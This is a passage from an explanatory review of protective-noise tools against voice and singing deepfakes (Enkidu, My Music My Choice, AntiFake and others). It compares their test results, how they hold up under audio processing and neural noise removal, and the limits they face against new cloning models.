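Neither source gives scores for clones of unprotected vocals, so it is unclear how much of the drop the noise caused. None of the three measures tests voice similarity, so a garbled clone that few people would want to release might still be recognisable as the singer.

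It is also unclear whether the test covered the kind of cloning that most concerns singers. STOI compares two recordings moment by moment, so the clone was presumably a version of the same performance. That fits the scenario in Binghamton University's *Deepfake songs are exploding. This tool shuts them down* (2026), where people make versions of a new Bad Bunny song in other famous voices. Preventing this may not prevent people from making Bad Bunny's voice sing a new song, which is a different task.

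Binghamton University says the protected vocal will sound exactly the same. But ScienceBlog reports that the instruments can mask some artefacts in it, so the change is evidently sometimes audible when the vocal plays alone. ScienceBlog does not name the cloning model and says the designers still plan to test a broader range of systems. They presented the work at a workshop that invited four-page papers, including early results (NeurIPS, 2025). The work is promising, but there is too little evidence for a musician to rely on it.

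### Enkidu

*Enkidu* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) protects speech quickly enough for real-time use. It learns one noise pattern for each person from a small set of their recordings, then repeats that pattern across any new recording. Because the slow optimisation happens in advance, protecting a minute of speech takes about a quarter of a second. In the same comparison, an earlier tool, AntiFake, would need about 28 minutes.

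Enkidu's designers assumed that they could not see inside the attacker's cloning model. They used a speaker-recognition network as a stand-in and looked for noise that moved the recording's embedding away from the original. With the signs written out, the program minimises:

λ · P(x, x̃) − |E(x) − E(x̃)|

Here x̃ is the protected recording, E computes the embedding and P again measures the change in sound. The method assumes that noise that disrupts a speaker recogniser will also disrupt a cloning model, because both need to represent who is speaking.

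Feng and colleagues tested Enkidu on six speech models: Speedy-Speech, FastPitch, YourTTS, Glow-TTS and two versions of Tacotron 2. Five speaker checks then compared each clone with the protected recording and with the original. The second comparison matters more, since an impostor wants to sound like the real person. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| Speaker check | Clone failed to match the protected recording | Clone failed to match the original |
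|---|---|---|
| ERes2Net | 89% | 97% |
| Cam++ | 77% | 80% |
| ResNet | 72% | 78% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 99% | 69% |
| X-Vector | 72% | 20% |
| Average | 82% | 69% |

The paper's text gives the first average as 87.67%, which does not match its table. The X-Vector check accepted four-fifths of the clones as the original speaker. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the check's higher error rate on ordinary speech, but a clone that passes a poor check can still do damage wherever someone uses that check. All the recordings came from one speaker, and the percentages are consistent with only 29 test clips. A voice that is easier or harder to disguise could give quite different results.

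Enkidu's noise changed the sound more than My Music My Choice's did, judging by a STOI of 0.71. An automatic estimate of listeners' opinions fell from 3.41 to 3.01 out of 5, although transcription software still got every word right. Weaker noise preserved the sound better but protected fewer clips, as the results for one speech model show:

| Noise level | Clones that failed to match the original | STOI | Estimated opinion score |
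|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 0.98 | 3.33 |
| 0.2 | 44% | 0.86 | 2.97 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.80 | 2.88 |
| 0.4 (default) | 70% | 0.71 | 3.01 |
| 1.0 | 63% | 0.57 | 2.62 |

Feng and colleagues describe the noise as nearly imperceptible, but these scores make that doubtful at the default level. At a level of 0.1, where the claim is most plausible, more than three-quarters of the clones still matched. Singers probably would not accept distortion on an album, though people might accept some in a voice message.

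### Compression, re-recording and changes of pitch or speed

Protective noise has to survive the processing that audio normally goes through online. Enkidu tests four kinds: reducing the audio's precision, lowering and restoring its sampling rate, rebuilding it from a simplified spectrogram, and filtering out background noise. After the precision was reduced or the audio was rebuilt, more than 85% of clones on average still failed to match the protected recording. Changing the sampling rate and filtering out noise weakened the protection slightly, but in most settings over 60% of clones still failed to match the original. None of these tests changed the pitch or speed, since restoring the sampling rate leaves both as they were.

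Other tools have similar gaps in their testing. *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech* (Pal, Juvela and colleagues, 2026) has a table of the processing that the designers of ten other protective methods tried. Four of the ten tests included compression, and one included simulated room acoustics, the closest any came to playing a recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again. None included a change of pitch or speed, and the table lists no processing for three of the methods.

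It is therefore an open question whether protective noise survives the alterations that got songs past Suno's filter. A speed change moves the noise to new frequencies along with the voice, so the noise may no longer shift the model's numbers in the intended direction. Reversing the change would restore much of the noise as well as the voice. Only an experiment could show which effect matters more for a given model.

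Fan and colleagues tested three tools, AntiFake, AttackVC and VoiceGuard, against simple processing, a category that includes filtering, compression and smoothing. They started with 739 clones that had fooled at least one of two speaker checks when the recordings were unprotected. When the recordings were protected, each check accepted about 10% of the clones on average. Simple processing raised that average to between 15% and 26%, so most of the protection survived.

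### Removing the noise

The main objection to protective noise is that an attacker can remove it with a neural network. Fan and colleagues tested this with existing methods designed for other purposes and with their own method, which rebuilds the speech to more closely resemble an unprotected recording. The table shows the share of clones that passed the speaker checks. The ranges cover results from both checks and, for simple processing, from two sets of methods.

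| Protective tool | Noise left in place | Simple processing | Best earlier neural method | Fan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15–16% | 11–19% | 40–45% | 66–76% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 22–39% | 73–78% | 75–86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 13–26% | 66–71% | 72–83% |

VoiceGuard gave the strongest protection before the noise was removed, but little afterwards. Twenty listeners also judged that clones made from the cleaned recordings sounded more like the real speaker than clones made from the protected ones. Fan and colleagues warn that protective noise may give people a false sense of security, which seems right for anyone facing a determined attacker.

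A designer could respond by accounting for the removal step when creating the noise. Fan and colleagues tried this with AttackVC and one cloning model, giving the protector full knowledge of the removal method. After removal, more than 80% of the clones still passed one of the speaker checks. The researchers approximated the calculation because the removal process has so many steps, so a better calculation might produce stronger noise. But a real protector would know much less about the attacker's methods than this one did.

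In Enkidu's own tests, the protection mostly survived ordinary noise filtering, which counts against the claim that any clean-up will defeat it. But filtering is a much weaker test than rebuilding the speech, and Fan and colleagues did not include Enkidu. My Music My Choice has no comparable result yet, and its designers acknowledge that they still need to measure how well it resists removal, according to ScienceBlog.

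*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of protective noise on 18 open cloning models, partly supports the designers' claims. Most of the models were newer than those in the Enkidu study. Noise from Enkidu and three other tools generally made the clones worse, though the effect varied by model. SafeSpeech and its variant SPEC worked better than Enkidu on most models. Running SPEC-protected recordings through a widely used program for removing background noise improved the clones only slightly, and they remained clearly worse than clones of unprotected recordings.

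These results are compatible with Fan and colleagues' because a program that removes traffic noise is not designed to restore a voice for cloning. Protective noise may therefore deter someone who uploads a clip to a cloning tool and gives up when the result sounds wrong. It is much less reliable against someone who suspects protection and looks for a way to remove it, and a garbled clone may raise that suspicion.

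An attacker who has downloaded a recording can also wait for better removal methods, while the speaker can't strengthen the noise in that copy. AttackVC (2020) and AntiFake (2023) both did badly against methods available in 2025.

### Old recordings and new models

Protective noise cannot protect clean recordings that people already have. *SongBsAb* (2024), which presents a similar tool for singing, advises artists to replace old songs with protected versions on every platform they control and to pursue pirated copies. It also suggests putting a different watermark in each recipient's copy of an unprotected song, so that the artist can trace a leak. These steps could reduce the number of clean recordings available, but a famous singer could hardly remove them all. VALL-E needed only three seconds of speech to clone a voice, and an old interview or a fan's concert video contains far more than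 that.

A person with few public recordings has more to gain from protective noise. Someone about to start a podcast, for example, could protect every episode. They should keep the clean originals private, in case they need them to restore their own voice after an illness.

Recordings are harder to protect against new cloning models. In Fan and colleagues' test, the speaker checks accepted at most 6% of clones from the four models that AntiFake's noise targeted, but between 33% and 46% from two models it did not target, even when no one had tried to remove the noise. Pal and colleagues expect particular difficulty with models that don't use a separate speaker embedding, because these models don't handle the voice separately from the rest of the generation process. Noise designed to shift an embedding may have much less effect on them. A music generator that learned a singer's voice in training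 may not need a new recording to clone it.

Protective noise could also interfere with upload screening. Enkidu makes a recording harder for speaker-recognition software to match to its speaker, and a service that blocks the cloning of certain voices may rely on similar software. If a politician published speeches with this noise, the service might fail to recognise the voice. The noise might still make the clone poor, but if it didn't affect the service's generator, it would have helped the recording pass the check without preventing the clone. A service could reduce this risk by adding noise-protected recordings of each blocked voice to its list, if the speakers or the tools' makers supplied them.
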